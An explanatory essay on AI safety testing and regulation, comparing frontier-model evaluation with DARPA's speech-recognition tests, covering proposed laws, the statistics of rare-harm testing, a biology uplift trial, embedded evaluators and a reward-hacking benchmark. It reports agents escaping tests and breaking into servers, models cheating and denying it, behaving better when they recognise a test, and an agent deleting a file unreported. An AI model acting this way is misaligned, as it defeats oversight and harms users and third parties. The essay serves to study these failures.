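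These incidents show a weakness in any rule that applies only at release. A model that escapes from a test, or that employees use to write code, can do harm before the company offers it to customers. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested testing models before internal use too, but most of the new obligations focused on products.

To close this gap, Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), proposed that Congress legislate on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. With access like an employee's, the evaluators could see how a company uses a model long before its release. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

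Amodei also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. He still rejects a general pause, because he thinks it would be unworkable and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on the same day for companies to prove that their safeguards work before they cross each new threshold of intelligence. They also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what its makers want, could become too far beyond human understanding to control.

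### Fear of success, distrust and self-interest

Demands for safety tests grew as the technology improved, as would be expected if fear was the cause. But models improved throughout the period, so any demand would have followed some success. The American order is more useful evidence because it had a specific trigger. Officials acted after Anthropic announced that Mythos was very good at hacking, and they would have had little reason to act if they had thought the company was exaggerating. The classified benchmark lets the government check such claims, but its purpose is to identify the strongest models for extra scrutiny.

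Amodei made the same connection between progress and danger in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He observed that within four years models had gone from barely producing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he worried that political institutions move too slowly to keep up.

A defender of Liberman's account could reply that the same logic still applies, except that developers now need permission instead of money. In both cases, someone outside the laboratory controls what the developer needs and asks for a test rather than rely on the developer's word. Sunak's remark about homework resembles a speech researcher's complaint in the 1980s about being back in first grade. The techniques are also similar, including the use of private test material, and NIST has a role in both cases.

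The resemblance lies more in how testing works than in why it began. Liberman's sequence starts with researchers failing to keep their promises, but OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-4 before anyone else outside the company had seen it or could be disappointed by it. The escapes and unintended actions of 2026 damaged the companies' credibility on safety and could well lead to stricter rules, but they can't explain Europe's AI Act, adopted in 2024, or California's SB 53, passed in 2025. Porter's engineers and accountants are a closer match, because they had to accept formal rules when powerful outsiders distrusted their judgment, whether or not they had failed.

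The remaining explanation is self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his "AI czar", called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. Typically, large companies accept costly rules that smaller competitors cannot afford.

Sacks had been making related arguments since September. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had orchestrated the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off that month's calls for reform.

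There is some evidence for the charge. Employees of the leading companies helped write the case for testing, and the companies wrote frameworks that later laws made compulsory. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A company that already pays for safety tests benefits when the law makes its rivals pay for them too. Amodei's theory of change, which he calls a "Race to the Top", involves pulling competitors towards Anthropic's practices, and he says it works better when Anthropic is ahead.

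Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it has adopted early versions of his five principles without waiting for a law. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Parekh reports that it already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. But a voluntary rule binds only the companies that choose it, and VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

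The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 fits either view. A company that believed in the longer wait might still be unable to adopt it alone because its rivals would overtake it, and a company that mainly wanted to slow its rivals would ask for the same law. The details of the rules are more informative. The $500 million limit in California and New York spares small companies, whereas regulatory capture usually puts them at a disadvantage. The proposed speed limit would also fall hardest on companies that use AI to build AI, which is the core of Anthropic's business plan in Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. However, if all its competitors had to wait as long, Anthropic could keep its position while spending less to compete.

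The federal framework is even harder to explain as regulatory capture. Anthropic had its two best models taken off the market, and OpenAI objected to the process even as it complied. Leading companies evidently want some rules and dislike others, as one would expect whether or not their fears are sincere. Self-interest probably helps explain why the state laws look so much like the companies' own frameworks. It is a poor explanation for the warnings from more than 1,100 employees, who were asking for their own work to slow down, although many presumably hold shares in their employers.

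The proposals had little support in Washington at first. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote the next day that they had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Their prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democratic leaders have backed calls for a bill, though the White House could resist one.

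Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would instead leave safety to the developers and rely on product liability, so that a company pays for the harm its products cause. Europe's stricter liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under liability, no official has to decide which tests matter, and a company has good reason to test its products carefully, including for dangers that a regulator has not thought of. But companies pay only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for harm on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

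## What a test could settle then and what it can settle now

Laws, company policies and the American framework now attach consequences to safety tests, so what those tests can establish matters a great deal. DARPA's speech tests could establish a good deal because they measured something fairly easy to measure, how often a machine gets a word wrong on average.

### Average errors and rare harms

Suppose that a recogniser has a word error rate of 10 per cent on a test of 5,000 words. If each word is an independent trial with an error rate of p, the standard error of a rate measured on n words is

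SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/5,000) ≈ 0.0042,

or 0.42 percentage points. About 95 per cent of such measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.42, or about 0.8 points. The funder can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 9.2 and 10.8 per cent.

Real errors aren't independent, because one misheard word can spoil the next and some speakers are harder to understand than others. If the 5,000 words carried only as much information as 1,250 independent ones, the margin would double to 1.7 points. That would still be small enough to distinguish a system with a 10 per cent error rate from one with 15 per cent.

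Many safety tests look for something that should almost never happen. Suppose that testers give a model 300 routine jobs in which it could switch off the software that monitors it, and it never does. If the true rate of this behaviour is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is given by

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

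Finding no harmful acts in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, or 10,000 harmful acts in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 runs can't show that. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs put an upper bound of about 3/n on the rate, so ruling out more than one harmful act in a million uses would take about three million clean runs.

Tests on that scale exist for some dangers. The security start-up Gray Swan holds public contests in which people try to get models to break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in the November 2026 contest, and 2.8 per cent succeeded. Ordinary users would presumably see fewer failures, because they aren't trying to cause them. But such a contest shows little about what a model might do unprompted during a long task that nobody thought to include.

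A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, so even a small test can give strong evidence that a model behaves badly, though it takes a very large one to show that it behaves well. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported on five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

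The calculations above also treat a model's mistakes as random noise. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is wrong for current AI systems, whose scores shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding conversation. In simplified form, their model of a score is

score = ability + systematic shift + random error.

More runs reduce random error but not systematic error. Three million runs with similar wording could all miss a failure that different wording would trigger.

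Changing the test also makes progress difficult to measure, as it did when DARPA moved to harder tasks. Costa compared seven models' results on two versions of METR's test of task length and found that a doubling on the older version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one. Anyone who joined the two sets of results into one line would misjudge how fast models were improving.

### From written answers to laboratory work

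Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from a score to a conclusion as

M ∧ A → I,

which means that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with certain assumptions A. DARPA's speech tests needed few assumptions because the test was a sample of the job. A score on unseen recordings was a good guide to other recordings of the same kind, though a poorer one to people who made up their own sentences.

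Nobody can test a model on a sample of real attempts to make biological weapons. Testers have to use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work, and assume that a model that answers them well would also help someone doing that work.

Anthropic has to make judgments of this kind to apply its thresholds. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which covers novel weapons.

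*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had the internet but no AI. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

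Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Yet the leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA to assemble, for example, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

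The trial is good evidence that written tests overstated how much the models of 2025 could help a beginner, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

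There were also signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers had not planned, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies and had an interest in the result, funded the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Two new models came out during the eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

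In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment of Mythos but doubted that tests like the company's would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The trial gives some support to that doubt. A laboratory study provides the most direct evidence, but it takes months and could easily miss a doubling of the odds. Written tests are quick enough to run on every new model, but the trial showed how poorly they can predict laboratory results. Developers can allow for both problems by adopting safeguards early, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, provided the margin of safety is larger than the jump in ability.

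### Models that recognise a test

A speech recogniser of 1988 processed a sentence the same way whether it came from NIST or from a visitor. Current models can often recognise a test from its content, and may respond differently when they do. Keeping the questions private, as NIST did with its recordings, doesn't solve this problem, because a new question can still look like a test question.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the published evidence on whether models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that a model had recognised a test in about 26 per cent of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Models say they recognise a test much less often than their internal activity suggests they do, so reading their answers isn't a reliable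 check.

Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it acted covertly more often, and when they introduced reasoning about being in a test, it did so less often. Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument requires only that behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use, whatever the cause. They don't claim that models are conscious.

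They define the difference as

D = P_T − P_U,

where P_T is how often the model does something under test conditions and P_U is how often it does it in ordinary use. (They write the second term with a different letter.) In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and the developer wants to be sure that it schemes in no more than 10 per cent of real cases. If D is −20 percentage points, then P_U = 5 − (−20) = 25 per cent. The model passes the test but breaks the limit in use. The 20-point gap is an illustration, not a measurement of any real model.

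An average over all runs cannot reveal such a gap. Suppose one model always behaves well in tests and never in use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half of the runs look like tests and half like ordinary use, each model scores 50 per cent overall, although D is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. A tester has to measure the two conditions separately to tell the models apart. A typical safety test measures only behaviour under test conditions, so the limit of 1 per cent from 300 clean runs would apply only to situations that the model treats the same way as that test.

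A dangerous result in a test proves that the model can produce it. A low rate of deception is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, because it might avoid deception only while it appears to be in a test. To find out whether it does, a tester needs records of real use or access to the model's internal activity, and the developers of the leading closed models control both.

### Who lets the tester in

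NIST tested for the agency that funded the speech laboratories, so it didn't depend on their goodwill, and it had nothing to gain from any particular result. Most outside evaluators of frontier models, by contrast, need the developer's permission to examine anything beyond the public product. Dave and colleagues point out that some are also paid by the companies they evaluate or sell those companies other services.

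How much access evaluators need depends on what they want to know. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, as the escapes of 2026 had already shown. It adds that the danger may also depend on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it hopes to become one of the evaluators based inside the companies.

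In September 2026 the leading companies promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its own risk assessments. The company said it could not publish all the relevant information, because some was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators could see that information and publish their conclusions instead.

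Anthropic also set out what it expects of evaluators, including that they own no shares in the company. A week later, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. A developer that chooses its evaluators and defines their independence has more influence over them than a speech laboratory had over NIST.

Evaluators have proposed standards of their own. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 people, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, ask for the following:

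- Evaluators should have full editorial control. No AI company should own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings. Companies may remove sensitive details, but only within a time limit.
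- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks.

These conditions allow a developer to pay for its own evaluation, which is one reason the protection against retaliation matters. They would also exclude some likely candidates. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is a large consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, so whether it qualifies would depend on its other business with Anthropic. The signatories have interests too, since several work for organisations, including METR, that evaluate models.

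Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give companies such time because publishing a weakness too early can help attackers. But the delay also gives the developer some control over when the public learns of a bad result.

A dispute at OpenAI soon showed how fragile access can be. In July 2026 a group of the company's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical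 contact.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

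The researchers reject this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, it had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared the company might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting what outside auditors could see.

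Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and employees who work with auditors can still break its rules. But even on OpenAI's account, the evaluator lost its main technical contact because of a decision by the company it had been investigating. The speech laboratories had no comparable power over David Pallett, who worked for the government. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access alone may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

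### The same 25 scenarios for every model

An outside tester can avoid much of this dependence by testing products that anyone can use. Gray Swan takes this approach with the tracker it launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task by cheating instead of doing what the user wanted. It scores 20 models from several developers on the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space in one of these scenarios. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report doing so.

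A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Testers run each variant of a scenario five times, but repeated runs of one scenario are likely to be similar, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. With 25 scenarios, each contributes up to 4 percentage points to a model's score. A single scenario could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and a different set of scenarios might reverse their order. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25, so one or two unusual scenarios can't explain its high score.

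Cheating is also harder to define than a wrong word. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Astra used a separate chess program in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. With only five games, its true rate of using the program could still be up to 45 per cent, but chance can't plausibly explain the drop from 20 out of 20. The original result partly measured how the model interpreted an ambiguous instruction.

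People or other AI models usually decide whether a run involved cheating, and both can be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds opportunities to cheat into programming tasks so that a computer can detect whether the model took one. This restores something like the automatic scoring that made NIST's tests easy to repeat, but only for the kinds of cheating the test's designer planned for.

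The tracker shares some features with DARPA's common task method but lacks others.

| Feature | DARPA's speech tests | Gray Swan's cheating test |
|---|---|---|
| Same task for all systems | Yes, most fully from June 1988 | Yes |
| Private test material | Yes, until just before the test | Yes |
| Tester separate from developers | Yes, a government body | Yes, a private company |
| One published measure | Yes | Yes |
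| Shared training data | Yes | No |
| Developers must explain their methods | Yes | No |
| Funder or regulator relies on the result | Yes, a funder | None so far |

Keeping test material private helps but doesn't guarantee a good benchmark. In a simulated AI market, Dave and colleagues found that private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. Gray Swan's independence also differs from NIST's, because Gray Swan sells security and so has a commercial reason to draw attention to dangers. A changelog entry for 2 December reads "Meta credit on Reward Hacking", which suggests that Meta, which also develops AI models, had some part in the cheating test.

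The greater loss may be the explanations, which once let a speech laboratory that did badly copy a better method. Google can see from the tracker that OpenAI's agents cheat less, but not how OpenAI achieved this.

A low score is also only indirect evidence about more serious behaviour. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Suspicion is reasonable when a model cheats in more than half of its runs. Concluding that a model is safe with important tasks because it rarely cheats on 25 small ones requires much stronger assumptions, including that it didn't recognise the small tasks as tests.
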